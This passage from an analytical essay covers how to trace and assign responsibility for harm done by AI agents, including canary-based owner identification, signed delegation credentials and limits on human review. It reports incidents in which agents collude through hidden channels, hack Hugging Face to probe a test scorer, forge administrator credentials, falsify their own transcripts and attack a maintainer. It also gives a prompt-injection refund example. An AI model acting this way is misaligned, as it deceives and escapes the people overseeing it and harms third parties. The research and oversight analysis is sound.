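The shares also depend on whom we include. Suppose we count the platform's permissive rule as a sixteenth mistake, which a limit of seven rooms per traveller would have corrected. The rule completes the harm if at least twelve holds come before it, which happens in a quarter of all orders. The platform's share is then $7,500, and each traveller's falls to $1,500. We can't use the formula to decide whether to include the platform, and it gives every traveller the same share, including the three whose assistants got no rooms.

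Hu and colleagues would divide the loss differently. They would base each party's share on their measure of its contribution, which is zero for every traveller. The platform could bear some of the loss if it should have foreseen the problem. The rest would go to the institutions that could have closed the gap, for example through standards or a compensation scheme.

Calculating Shapley values exactly takes many reruns. Fifteen holds can be right or wrong in 32,768 combinations, so running each combination five times would take about 164,000 reruns. In Li and colleagues' small workflows, the exact calculation needed an average of 3,285 reruns, while their own program needed 25. Shah saves time by sampling some of the orders at random, which makes the shares less certain. *Who Deserves the Reward?* (2026), which uses credit to train agents, calls the full calculation intractable and removes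 one agent at a time instead. Removing one at a time would again give every hotel subagent a share of zero.

*Semantic Cooperative Games for Contribution Attribution in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) avoids reruns by estimating each agent's contribution from the recorded messages. This takes far less computation, but it doesn't directly test whether a change would have led to a different outcome. Rerunning the hotel case would also require a copy of the platform and the cooperation of every company whose assistant took part.

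### Asking the agent why

Asking the subagent why it held ten rooms would be much easier. It might have written down a reason before acting, since many models produce reasoning text first, and a harness can save whatever part of that text the provider makes available. That text at least comes from the run in question, unlike an answer given afterwards.

Both kinds of text can leave out what changed the model's behaviour. Turpin, Michael and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models multiple-choice examples in which the right answer was always (A). This made the models choose (A) more often on new questions, but in their explanations they gave other reasons for the answer and almost never mentioned the pattern.

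*Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (Anthropic, 2025) describes a similar test on models that reason at length before answering. The researchers added a hint to a question and looked at cases where the hint changed the answer. Claude 3.7 Sonnet's reasoning mentioned the hint in about 25% of these cases, and DeepSeek R1's in about 39%. These percentages may not hold for current agents, because both models are now old and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from booking hotels. Still, the test shows that a sensible account of a decision can leave out the factor that changed it.

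A model's account of another agent's failure has a related weakness. When Canale and Soulis gave GPT-6 Luna the same 62 failures twice, it named the same step only 74% of the time. Most of the models that In and colleagues tested scored between 7.4 and 8.3 out of 10 when a model graded their explanations of failures. The grader compared the explanations with those of human experts, so a high score shows that an explanation is one experts might give, not that fixing the step would have worked. In Canale and Soulis's test, GPT-6 Astra agreed most often with the other models about where a run went wrong, but it ranked eighth at repairing the runs.

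Explanations are still useful as leads. One of Shah's examples is a customer-service agent that pays a refund after reading a message with a hidden instruction to ignore its rules. If asked why it paid, the agent might say the customer was entitled to the money. An investigator can delete the hidden instruction, run the agent again several times and see whether the refunds stop.

The same test would work on Ana's subagent. If the subagent wrote in its saved reasoning that it held ten rooms because prices were rising, the investigator can rerun it with prices that aren't rising and everything else unchanged. If it still holds ten rooms in most reruns, rising prices were probably not the reason. The cause may instead be a line in the platform's rules, or a tendency of the underlying model that doesn't appear anywhere in the trace.

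## Finding out who is behind an agent

A court can order a company to hand over its traces only if somebody can name the company. The booking platform has an account for every hold, but those accounts may not identify the companies behind the fifteen assistants. An account is only a login, and it can be several steps away from the person who wanted the room.

The wedding party can see only that the hotel is full. The hotel's records identify the platform, and the platform's records identify an account. If the company that runs Ana's assistant makes all its customers' bookings through one account, that account identifies the company, and only the company can say that the customer was Ana. Each of them can identify only the next one, so one deleted log or one refusal to answer can end the search.

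People can also rent accounts, open them under false names or share them. Sharing happens even inside one organisation. In its technical report on the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI describes giving many of its research agents the same login to an internal server, so nobody could tell the agents apart by their login.

Recognising the model behind an agent doesn't help much in finding who deployed it, because thousands of deployers may use the same model. Some developers can put a watermark, a hidden statistical pattern, into the text their models produce. *Who Owns This Agent?* points out that this shows at best which model wrote a message, not which customer was using it.

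The same paper also explains that the victim can see what the agent did but not the account behind its model calls, while the model's vendor can see the calls and the account but not what the agent did with the answers.

### How OpenAI traced the Hugging Face attack to itself

Agents broke into Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July 2026. The company contained the attack and disclosed it on 16 July. It reconstructed more than 17,000 recorded events and knew that an autonomous agent was responsible, but it didn't know which model powered the agent, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026). It also reported the intrusion to law enforcement, according to The Record's *OpenAI models behind breach of Hugging Face systems, companies say*.

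OpenAI gives the following dates for its side of the story:

- **17 July:** OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer, to ask whether the attack had affected OpenAI's data.
- **19 July:** A monitoring tool flagged unusual activity on OpenAI's own research servers. Nothing yet connected it with Hugging Face.
- **20 July:** OpenAI's investigators found Hugging Face credentials among files that the agents had stored in an account at another company. They alerted Hugging Face, which had already replaced two of those credentials during its own response to the attack. Hugging Face had also come across the same storage account, and the name of an OpenAI server.
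- **21 July:** OpenAI disclosed publicly that its models were responsible.

Each match would be weak evidence alone. Many of the credentials the agents used had already leaked onto the internet, and an intruder can route an attack through someone else's server. It's much less likely that the same credentials, the same storage account and an OpenAI server would all turn up in both investigations by chance. OpenAI could also check the agents' own records.

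This took only a week from the end of the attack, but it depended on luck. According to OpenAI, the activity that set off the alert on 19 July played no part in the attack on Hugging Face. Other agents had misbehaved on OpenAI's servers, and the investigation happened to turn up the credentials. OpenAI had also missed an earlier chance on 27 June, when its staff traced an alert to the same kind of test and decided they didn't need to stop it.

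Anyone reading Hugging Face's logs could easily have blamed the wrong people. The agents had found fourteen users' password-like tokens in a public dataset, and they also used another organisation's application as a relay. Treating the account holders as the attackers would have put the blame on people whose only mistake was letting a token leak.

### What METR established about the agents

OpenAI let two staff members of METR, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, and a colleague from Redwood Research examine the agents' records. They spent six days at OpenAI and focused on 7 to 13 July. Their data included more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 1,300 transcripts containing the reasoning text the models had produced.

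METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) concludes that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, found a way to leave one another messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. OpenAI was testing the agents' hacking skills with a set of exercises called ExploitGym. To pass an exercise, an agent had to break into a practice target and retrieve hidden data. Some exercises were impossible by mistake, and the agents given these looked for ways to cheat.

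Within hours the agents worked out how to generate the hidden data without breaking into anything. But they had read the paper describing ExploitGym and inferred that a scorer would check how they got the data. METR thinks they attacked Hugging Face mainly to find out how the scorer worked, rather than to steal answers. As far as METR could tell, OpenAI had never switched on the check they expected, so they could have submitted the forged data and passed.

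Nobody at OpenAI asked for the attack, and METR found that some agents acknowledged in their reasoning that it was outside their task before they joined in. Many agents took their instructions from other agents. One agent sent roughly a tenth of all the assignments on the message board while it was active, and others passed on parts of the work it assigned. Nine of thirty runs that METR picked at random had received work that led back to this agent. OpenAI was the principal throughout, but the delegation chain contained a long stretch that no person had set up.

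METR couldn't give a complete account. Some of the agents' communication was missing from the data, and the rest was so extensive that the investigators had to leave much of the reading to AI agents, which they describe as often unreliable. They also found that in about 7% of the transcripts they evaluated, agents had made the record show a different command from the one they ran. The false entries were few and small, but a record is much less useful as evidence if the agent under investigation could edit it.

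The investigation left out OpenAI's earlier incidents and did not check the company's own report. OpenAI could remove confidential details, though METR says the text notes every important removal. METR took no payment but used about $400,000 worth of free access to OpenAI's models. The Decoder reports that METR has also called for fuller inquiries, which could take weeks or months, into whether such behaviour comes from particular training runs. If it does, the cause would be much earlier than any step in July.

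### The RubyGems attack and a four-month delay

RubyGems is a public registry where programmers share packages of Ruby code. On 11 and 12 May 2026, somebody uploaded more than 2,000 junk packages, and the registry had to stop new sign-ups for about four days. On 13 May, The Hacker News' *GemStuffer Abuses 150+ RubyGems to Exfiltrate Scraped U.K. Council Portal Data* (2026) described packages containing pages copied from British councils' websites. The report named no culprit, and the motive was unclear because the pages were already public.

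On 11 September, in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, Kitts, Larsen and Von Arx (2026) attributed the packages to OpenAI's agents. They were outside both RubyGems and OpenAI and had no access to the agents' reasoning. Their only evidence was the public packages and their conversations with the services affected.

Many packages had "oai" in their name, author field or associated email address. This is weak evidence by itself, because anyone could have put those letters there. The packages also seemed to contain code written by a language model, but that now rules out few suspects.

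The researchers' best evidence was a resemblance to another incident. They had just reported that agents had turned a little-known German wiki into a message board, and OpenAI had confirmed that those agents were its own. The RubyGems agents sought similar public documents and fetched them through the same service, which 1,397 packages mentioned. Willison (2026), commenting on the RubyGems report in *OpenAI agents carried out an undisclosed attack on RubyGems*, finds this resemblance the most convincing point.

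The closest match is from June, when agents still publishing packages on RubyGems went to 49 of the same online resources as the wiki agents, according to Хакер's *Агентов OpenAI связали с атакой на RubyGems* (2026). The agents in May were mostly looking for other files. The evidence firmly links the June packages to the wiki agents, while the May packages are linked to both the June packages and the wiki agents by their methods and labels. That is a reasonable inference, but I wouldn't call it proof.

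OpenAI has since confirmed part of this in a statement quoted in Infosecurity Magazine's *OpenAI Agent Swarm Hacks RubyGems Package Manager*, which says its agents used RubyGems to reach the internet "to carry out benign tasks and retrieve public information". The statement establishes whose agents they were but not everything they did, since the researchers also report that the agents ran their own code on another site's servers and tried to steal users' access keys. TechRadar's *RubyGems say OpenAI agents responsible for undisclosed swarm attack against its infrastructure* reports that RubyGems' team searched for signs that the theft had worked and found none, but that the researchers couldn't rule it out entirely.

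According to the researchers, OpenAI had never told RubyGems that it was responsible. Willison's two possible explanations are that OpenAI still couldn't find the attack in its own logs, even after the Hugging Face and wiki incidents, and that it knew and kept quiet. Either would be a problem for proposals to trace agents by asking the vendor.

### A late warning and an anonymous owner

An agent accessed a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme, on 18 June 2026, but the Australian government did not learn of it until 10 September, twelve weeks later. After a delay that long, the relevant logs may be gone.

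A private owner can be harder to find than a company. In February 2026, an agent under the name MJ Rathbun submitted code to Matplotlib, a popular library for drawing graphs. Scott Shambaugh, a volunteer who helps maintain it, rejected the code, and the agent published a blog post attacking him. The agent ran on OpenClaw, which a private person can deploy without involving a company, so there was nobody obvious to complain to.

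Shambaugh publicly asked the owner to get in touch. The owner eventually did so anonymously and described the agent as a social experiment. The agent had its own accounts, and the owner had switched it between several companies' models so that no single company could see everything it did. Shambaugh therefore still had nobody he could hold responsible.

### Searching a vendor's logs for planted content

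*Who Owns This Agent?* describes a canary-based method meant to find an agent's owner without relying on confessions or coincidences. The paper appeared in May 2026, and a later version discusses the Hugging Face attack. Somebody places distinctive content, called a canary, where the agent will read it. The agent's harness passes the canary to the model, so it ends up in the vendor's log beside the account that paid for the call.

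Suppose a badly configured agent checks a small shop's prices thousands of times an hour and keeps crashing its website. The shop complains to an authority, which could be the police or a hosting company's abuse team. The method then has four steps:

1. **Plant the canary.** The authority adds a product with a made-up code, such as QX-48213, to a page that the agent visits.
2. **Ask the vendors.** The authority notes when the agent loaded the page and sends the code to each vendor, with a short period of time to search.
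3. **Search the logs.** Each vendor checks the inputs of all sessions active in that period. The authority never sees the other customers' sessions.
4. **Act on the result.** A vendor that finds the code can warn the account holder or suspend the account. It can also give the account details to the authority through the proper legal process.

Step 1 is easy if the agent answers messages or keeps returning to the same place. Otherwise the authority has to guess where the agent will go next. A wrong guess doesn't implicate anyone, because a canary that no agent reads produces no match.

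An exact code works only if it reaches the model unchanged. A voice agent's software may transcribe it wrongly, and a web agent may summarise the page before passing it to the model. An owner who wants to stay hidden can have another program reword everything before it reaches the vendor. For these cases, the paper proposes semantic canaries, features of the content's meaning or style. In a phone call, the authority's caller might sound anxious, keep mentioning a sister and ask for every price twice.

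Lots of callers sound anxious, so one such feature identifies nobody. The authority instead draws a secret set K of k features from a longer list and works all of them into the conversation. The vendor runs a classifier, a program that detects the features, on every session in the period. If S is the set of features it finds in a session, the session matches when

|S ∩ K| ≥ m

which means that at least m of the k secret features are present. A higher m gives fewer false matches but misses more of the real ones.

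### How well canaries work

Exact codes worked very well in the paper's tests with cooperative owners. The search found every code that reached the model, so codes failed only when they were lost before reaching it. Ordinary web-processing software kept most visible codes, but language model summaries removed more of them.

The researchers tested semantic canaries on synthetic conversations, web pages and sessions of an agent doing hacking exercises. The results below are for five secret features. "Rewording" means the owner's software paraphrased everything, and "targeted rewriting" means it had the full list of possible features and changed any it found.

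| Setting | Features needed | Found, no evasion | Found after rewording | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Conversations | 3 of 5 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Web pages | 4 of 5 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 of 5 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

Even a low rate of false matches is a problem when the search covers many conversations. If 10,000 conversations are active in the search period, a rate of 1.5% produces about 150 wrong sessions alongside the right one. With web pages it would be about 1,060. Requiring all five features on web pages cuts the false matches to 2.0%, but the search then finds only 86.3% of the marked pages. In the paper, the result is a ranked list for investigators to review, which is sensible because nobody should lose an account over one match. A second canary at a different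 time would also shorten the list.

Evasion makes the agent less useful to its owner, because the features are part of the content the agent needs to understand. With nine secret features, targeted rewriting made the messages about twice as long and lost more than a quarter of the names and numbers in them. The most cautious owner would discard every input with too many features from the list. In one test, this meant discarding 84% of ordinary conversations, which would make a scam much less profitable.

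These tests used fairly small models and no real vendor's logs. In two of the three settings, the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones, which may have made the features easier to detect.

The method depends completely on the vendor, which must keep its logs, link each session to the right account, search honestly and not warn the customer. In the Hugging Face case, OpenAI was both the vendor and the agents' owner, so it would have had to search for evidence against itself. It would also have had to search the records of its internal tests, which may be separate from the logs of customers' calls.

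According to the paper, existing methods of investigation are good enough for single incidents and too slow only for large numbers of them. The RubyGems case makes me doubt that they are good enough for single incidents. It took four months, and the link came from volunteers who happened to be studying something similar.

In the hotel case, the platform could use the confirmation number it already sends for each hold as a canary, since any long string that is unique in the search period will work. If the platform gave Ana's number to the model vendors, one of them could find the session that received it. But the vendor could trace that session only to its customer, the company behind the assistant, and the company would still have to look up Ana.

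### Identifiers and signed permission

Canaries help after an agent has behaved suspiciously, whereas identifiers and credentials are attached to the agent from the start. An identifier is a name or number included in an agent's requests, like a number plate. On its own, it proves only that somebody wrote it. The "oai" in the RubyGems packages was such an identifier, and it happened to be true.

A digital signature makes an identifier harder to fake. The agent's deployer creates a pair of keys, keeps one private and publishes the other. The harness signs each request with the private key, and anyone with the public key can check the signature. A valid signature shows that someone with access to the private key signed the request and that nobody has changed it since.

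That still doesn't show for whom the agent was working. A signed delegation credential does this with a second kind of statement, in which the principal says what the agent may do. For Ana's booking it could work like this:

1. Ana's account signs a permission that lets her assistant book one room at this hotel for one weekend in December, valid until Friday.
2. The assistant signs a permission that passes this task to its subagent and adds no new powers.
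3. The subagent signs its request and sends it to the platform with both permissions.
4. The platform checks every signature and expiry date, and checks that no step grants more than the step before.

These credentials would let the platform trace the whole chain back to Ana, or to a pseudonym that her provider could link to her under a court order. They would also have let the platform prevent the wedding party's loss by refusing the subagent's request for ten rooms, because the subagent had permission for only one. Fifteen holds of one room each would have left 105 rooms free.

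The four kinds of evidence prove different things:

| Evidence | What it proves | What it leaves open |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Plain identifier | Somebody wrote this name | Whether the name is true |
| Signed identifier | The sender had the agent's private key | For whom the agent was acting |
| Signed delegation credential | Someone with the principal's key gave this permission | Whether the principal wanted this particular act |
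| Canary match | A session under this account probably read the planted content | Who controlled the account |

Much of the technology already exists. OAuth, the standard that lets an app read your calendar without learning your password, issues tokens with limited permissions. A 2020 extension, Token Exchange, lets a token record who is acting for whom, including earlier links in a chain. But those earlier links are only informational, and a service must not use them to decide what to allow. This record is enough to help an investigator, but not enough for step 4 above.

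Work on agents in particular is at an early stage. The Internet Engineering Task Force, which writes many of the internet's technical standards, has a group working on signatures for automated programs that visit websites. The American standards agency NIST began an initiative on agent standards in February 2026, which covers identity and authorisation. In August, Reid and colleagues still listed standards for agent identity among the missing infrastructure that other controls depend on. The basic idea dates back to at least 1996, when Karnow proposed tagging agents' messages.

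An identifier on every request would also reduce privacy, because websites could follow an honest user's agent around the internet, much as advertisers follow people now. Canaries avoid this because nobody needs to identify an agent until it causes trouble. I think signed permission makes most sense for purchases, bookings and changes to other people's records, where the harm is greater and people often have to identify themselves anyway.

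### Local models, stolen keys and acts nobody authorised

An open-weight model is one that anybody can download and run. If the owner of a harmful agent runs one at home, no vendor has a log to search, so the canary method does not cover this case. The method still works if the owner rents the same model from a hosting company. According to the paper, most serious operators will probably use vendors, because vendors offer the most capable models with the least effort, but this advantage shrinks as downloadable models improve.

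Signatures and delegation credentials don't depend on where the model runs, so a booking platform could turn away every agent that lacks them, including one on a home computer. But the owner could then have the agent pose as a human customer, and to stop this, the platform would have to check its human customers too. Credentials would be hardest to require on websites that anyone can read without logging in.

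Stolen credentials are a particular problem for signatures. An ordinary token works for whoever holds it, as the Hugging Face users found out. Tying the token to a private key helps because a thief then needs both, and making the token expire quickly limits the damage. But thieves can steal keys too. During the July incidents, agents obtained a signing key from one of OpenAI's internal servers and used it to issue themselves administrator credentials, which the server accepted as genuine. The signatures were mathematically valid, although nobody with the authority to grant that access had done so.

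When an agent logs in to a shop with a stolen customer account, the shop's records lead to the customer, but a canary leads to the account that paid for the model. If the thief has also stolen access to the model, that account belongs to a second innocent party. The model's vendor can still cut off the agent, which may be more urgent than finding the thief.

The third difficulty remains even when identification works. After 20 July everyone knew that OpenAI was the principal behind the agents at Hugging Face, but its staff had authorised the tests, not the attack. Finding out who authorised an agent is therefore different from finding out who authorised an act. Only delegation credentials record anything about which acts were authorised, and they are only as precise as their wording. If Ana's permission says "one room", a hold on ten is plainly outside it, but if it says "book my hotel",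 the platform can't tell whether she authorised the hold. Whether she should pay for a hold that she didn't authorise is a separate legal question.

Sometimes the person who wanted the act isn't in the chain. Suppose a rival hotel hides an instruction in a web page, telling any booking agent that reads it to hold ten rooms, and Ana's subagent obeys. If her permission was vague enough to cover the hold, every signature is valid. The confirmation number leads to her assistant's company, and the company's records lead to Ana. To find the rival, an investigator has to look at what the subagent read before it held the rooms.

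## Why people delegate more than they can check

Ana could have prevented much of this trouble by reading her subagent's request before it went out and noticing that it said ten rooms. Checking one booking takes a few seconds, but people turn to agents because they have more work of this kind than they can do, and they usually can't keep up with checking it either.

### How delegation feeds itself

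Imagine an online shop where two employees answer 200 emails a day. Customers start using software assistants, which can write a complaint in seconds and follow it up every morning. At 2,000 emails a day, the employees can't read them all, so the shop sets up an agent to answer. The customers' assistants reply to the agent, and the number of emails rises again. A year later, one employee has left and the other has forgotten how to issue a refund by hand. The shop could still go back to having people answer the emails, but it would first have to hire and train many more of them.

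This kind of growth is easiest to count in software. GitHub, the site where most programmers store and share code, received about a billion commits (saved changes) in 2025, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude writes 80% of its own code*. By mid-2026 it was receiving 275 million a week, a rate of about 14 billion a year. Agents probably account for much of the increase, but the only one counted separately is Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, which made 4.5% of the public commits.

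### From Wiener to Karnow

In *Some Moral and Technical Consequences of Automation* (1960), the mathematician Norbert Wiener argued that people can in theory correct a machine, but if it works much faster than they do, their correction may come too late. They therefore need to be sure beforehand that they have given the machine the purpose they really want. Wiener also noted that we want a servant to be both intelligent and obedient, but cannot fully have both.

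In *Ironies of Automation* (1983), the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge observed that designers automate a factory process because they consider operators unreliable, then ask the same operators to monitor the machinery and take over when it fails. But people can't watch for more than about half an hour when almost nothing happens on the display, and the skills they need for taking over fade without practice. If a computer makes the decisions because it can weigh more information more quickly than the operator can, the operator also can't check them as they happen.

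*Agents that Reduce Work and Information Overload* (1994), by the MIT computer scientist Pattie Maes, describes programs that learned to sort email and schedule meetings by observing their users. Users decided how much to check by setting two confidence thresholds. The program acted alone if its confidence in an action was above the higher threshold, and if it was between the two, the program suggested the action and waited for approval. Maes expected users to trust the program more as they saw its suggestions turn out well.

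Two years later, Karnow applied the idea to the whole economy. Computers allow systems to become more complex, and the complexity requires more computing, so he thought a return to manual processing was impossible. He quoted an analyst who predicted that agents would be the only way to search the internet, because organising could not keep pace with the growth of information. People did come to use software to search, but mostly search engines rather than personal agents. "Impossible" is also too strong, since a company can return to manual work if it is willing to do much less of it, though competition may prevent that.

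### The price of checking

Suppose Ana's assistant asks her to approve the hold while she is in a meeting. By the time she answers, twelve other subagents have taken all 120 rooms. She has lost a room by being cautious, without helping the wedding party.

Companies face the same problem, because checking takes time and money now, while the harm it prevents may come later or fall on somebody else. Karnow mentions that the software company Corel released its drawing program knowing that it crashed, apparently to meet a deadline. Today some employers also press their staff to use AI. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) notes that Shopify made effective use of AI a basic expectation of every employee, and that Coinbase fired engineers who wouldn't adopt the tools.

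Competition doesn't always discourage checking. A bank that has to refund customers for every wrong payment has a good reason to check payments. The pressure to check less is strongest where outsiders bear the loss and customers can't see how carefully a company checks, and both are true of the hotel.

### How many people it would take

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents were working at any one time in August on its most-used internal platform, according to Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?*. Suppose that each agent takes one action a minute and that a person needs 30 seconds to check an action.

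people needed = agents × actions per minute × minutes per check = 30,000 × 1 × 0.5 = 15,000

These 15,000 people would have to check around the clock. A full-time employee works about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so the company would need about 63,000 employees for this job alone.

The first assumption seems about right. Anthropic reported more than a billion agent decisions in August, and if they all came from these 30,000 agents, each made roughly 0.75 a minute. That would reduce the 15,000 people needed to about 11,000. The time per check is less certain, because a person can approve a request to list files in two seconds but might need half an hour to understand a long piece of code. The work would take 2,500 people at five seconds per check and 150,000 at five minutes.

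Anthropic leaves nearly all of this checking to machines. Soni reports in *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* that software screens every action before an agent carries it out and blocked about one decision in 47,000, or at least 21,000 in the month. According to Mint, a second system looks for problems afterwards and flags about 100,000 transcripts a week for further automated review. About 50 a week reach a human. Whether 50 is enough depends on how well the software chooses them, which outsiders can't judge from these figures.

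### What users approve

By default, Claude Code used to ask users for permission before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these requests, and its *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) puts the figure at 97%. In ITPro's *Does Your AI Need a Psychologist?*, the head of AI adoption at a software company suggests that a 99% approval rate is probably a sign of rubber-stamping. But a high rate alone can't show that, because a user who reads every request carefully will still approve 97 of 100 if 97 are harmless.

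To find out what users miss, Anthropic paid 1,053 professional testers to work with Claude Code and replaced one request in each session with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers refused it. They caught about 17% of the dangerous commands that appeared early in a session and about 5% of those that appeared after 50 or more requests.

Anthropic used this study to justify replacing the requests with its own automated check, which blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers also weren't working on their own projects, so they had nothing to lose from a mistake, and real users may be more careful. But that doesn't explain why the testers got worse during a session, because they had just as little to lose at the beginning.

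Many users avoid permission requests. By June 2026, about half of those who used the command-line version had written rules that approved certain commands in advance. Many of these rules approved any code in a language such as Python, which in practice permits almost any command. A quarter of interactive sessions started with the permission checks switched off.

Users also delegate more as they gain experience. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that people with fewer than 50 sessions let Claude Code run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, while people with 750 sessions did so in more than 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, in about 9% of its turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic takes this to mean that they had stopped approving each step and were watching for trouble. That may be partly true, but users most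 often interrupted to supply missing technical information or a correction, and they also interrupted when the agent was slow or stuck.

The same study looked at agents that other companies had built on Anthropic's models. A human was involved in some way in 87% of tool calls on the simplest tasks but only 67% on the most complex ones, where mistakes are presumably harder to spot. Claude estimated these figures, and Anthropic couldn't see any review that took place outside the calls.

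People do object when asked a question they can answer. Users rejected 39% of the plans Claude Code presented for whole tasks, compared with 3% of individual requests. A plan describes what the user will get, while a single command may mean little even to someone who reads it.

### What reviewers of code catch

Programmers usually submit a change as a pull request, so that a colleague can check it for mistakes they missed before merging it into the shared code. A study by He and colleagues covered 802 developers at a software company whose technology chief had told them to double their output with AI. The average developer went from 21 pull requests a month in early 2025 to 44 in April 2026. After allowing for company-wide trends, the researchers attribute a rise of about 46% to the AI tools.

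The number of reviewers didn't keep up. The company's total volume of pull requests tripled while its pool of reviewers grew by half, and the review process changed as follows:

| Share of pull requests | Before | April 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Reviewed by at least one human | 89% | 68% |
| Reviewed with a written human comment | 39% | 21% |
| Reviewed by AI | 19% | 84% |

Despite this, the share of pull requests that developers merged fell only from 91% to 85%, and the share that undid an earlier change declined slightly. This is good evidence that the code didn't suddenly become much worse. Perhaps much of the human review had been catching few faults, or the AI reviewers were catching the same ones.

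The data don't show that code quality stayed the same. Developers undo a change only after somebody notices a problem, and growth in other work can hide an increase in these reversals. A steady merge rate is weak evidence of quality if reviewers have become more lenient. The researchers had no figures on outages or on how hard the code will be to maintain, and they say they can't rule out a decline in quality. Even if the new code is as good as the old, fewer people at the company have read it.

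Evidence from public code is mixed. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) covers 224 organisations that develop AI or run AI projects. Someone other than the author reviewed about 80% of pull requests with no sign of AI, and the rate was typically about eight percentage points lower for those with such signs. For contributors who run fleets of agents, it fell below 30%. But these contributors already had less review in early 2024, before anyone used these agents, when their rate was only about 50%. The gap between AI and other pull requests also disappears when the results are weighted by contributor, which suggests that a few prolific people produce most of it.

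*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that developers closed most pull requests written by a human with AI without explicit review. But *How Do AI Coding Agents Contribute to Software Development?* (2026) found that pull requests from four out of five agents drew more comments than human ones, although developers merged them faster on average. Some of these comments may come from bots, which wrote about half of the comments at the company that He and colleagues studied, but AI-written pull requests there still drew about 9% more comments from humans. It seems that people who review an agent's code often take it seriously, but that too few people review it.

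### How delegation makes tracing harder

If a change goes unread, no one can later describe what happened to it. At the company He and colleagues studied, nearly a third of changes had no human reviewer by April 2026, and people approved most of the others without writing anything. A logged approval proves only that somebody clicked. The study of paid testers suggests that a user who approved a dangerous command after 50 other requests may well not have noticed the danger.

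An agent with too much to do can also delegate, which makes the chain longer. Anthropic explains that the agent that starts a subagent gives it instructions in the same form as a user's request, so every task looks fully authorised. If Ana's assistant had told its subagent to hold ten rooms, the subagent's trace would contain an order for ten rooms and no sign that Ana had wanted only one. Anthropic therefore checks tasks when an agent delegates them, while it can still compare them with the user's request.

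The records become too long to read. At 30 seconds each, reading a billion decisions would take one person more than 4,000 years of full-time work. An investigator rarely needs to read them all, but someone has to find the ones that matter. METR's investigators, for example, had to leave much of the reading on the Hugging Face attack to AI agents, so they too were delegating more than they could check.

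Finally, users may not know what they authorised. Anthropic describes an employee who asked Claude Code to "clean up old branches", meaning separate lines of work on the same code. The agent tried to delete branches on the shared server, although the employee may have meant only the copies on one computer. In another case, a user wrote "cancel my job", and the agent picked the job with the most similar name, which could have belonged to someone else. Asking the users afterwards might not settle what they had authorised, because they may never have thought about the difference. Someone who clicked "don't ask again" three weeks earlier may not remember it.

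### Whether limits make agents useless

Karnow thought that agents restricted enough to be predictable would be useless. If he was right, people must either accept whatever agents do or stop using them. Three common kinds of limit test his claim.

Permission limits control what an agent may access or change. Anthropic estimated that 80% of tool calls by agents built on its models came from agents with at least one safeguard, such as restricted permissions or human approval. Some of these safeguards may be weak, but companies probably wouldn't pay for so many agents if they were useless.

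A limit can also be too tight. Claude Code can run in a sandbox, which cuts it off from the rest of the computer and the network. Anthropic calls this safe but says that someone has to configure every new ability, and that any task requiring the network breaks the isolation. Karnow has a point here, because a booking agent can't book anything without a network connection.

Anthropic's auto mode is an automated check designed to stop only dangerous actions. In tests, an early version blocked 0.4% of harmless actions, and a blocked agent usually found another way to do its job. Anthropic reports that business customers who used auto mode produced about 25% more pull requests, although the keenest users may have been the first to switch it on. But the check is itself a language model and can misjudge. The early version missed 17% of 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions,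 usually because it identified the danger but wrongly classed the action as one the user had agreed to.

Spending caps limit how much money an agent can lose. ITPro describes an agent that settles small differences on invoices within a tolerance set by the finance team and sends the rest to a person. Changes to a supplier's bank details go through a separate check that the agent doesn't control. The agent can still do most of its work, and the company knows its maximum loss on any one invoice.

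But caps on single agents don't limit the total. If 30,000 agents can each spend $500, together they can spend $15 million. A spending cap also wouldn't have helped the wedding party if holding a room was free. Ana's subagent needed a limit on how many rooms it could hold, and somebody had to realise that beforehand.

**Sampled review** leaves the agents alone and checks some of their actions afterwards. If people review a randomly chosen share s of all actions, a reviewer notices a harmful action with probability c, and the agents repeat that action n times, then

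chance of catching it at least once = 1 − (1 − s × c)ⁿ

If reviewers check 1% of actions and never miss a harmful one, they have a 1% chance of catching a harmful action that happens once, and a 95% chance of catching at least one instance of a harmful action that agents repeat 300 times. If they notice only 13.6% of the harmful actions they check, as the paid testers did, the 95% chance falls to about a third. Checking 1% of the actions of 30,000 agents would take 150 people working at once, on the same assumptions that gave 15,000 for checking every action.

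Sampling can't reliably prevent a single disastrous action, so people would still have to approve irreversible actions beforehand. Anthropic estimated that only 0.8% of tool calls by its customers' agents were irreversible. If the same share applied to the 30,000 agents, 120 people could check all their irreversible actions. Including the people who check the sample, the total would be 270, which a large company could afford.

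Karnow's claim is therefore too strong, because he treated predicting an agent's decisions and limiting their effects as the same thing. If Ana's subagent may book only one room, it can still choose the website, the price and when to book, and nobody has to predict those choices.

His argument does hold for harms that nobody thought to limit. Holding ten rooms is easy to reverse and may cost nothing, so it could pass all three kinds of check. A reviewer who saw the hold in a sample might not object either, unless they knew how many other assistants were doing the same.

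### Holding the delegator to account

The travellers and their assistants' suppliers chose to use software they couldn't supervise. One could argue that whoever chooses to delegate should answer for the result, even when it is hard to check. Business people often take this view. A chief executive quoted by ITPro says the company deploying an agent has to answer for its use, even if the vendor shares the blame for a defect.

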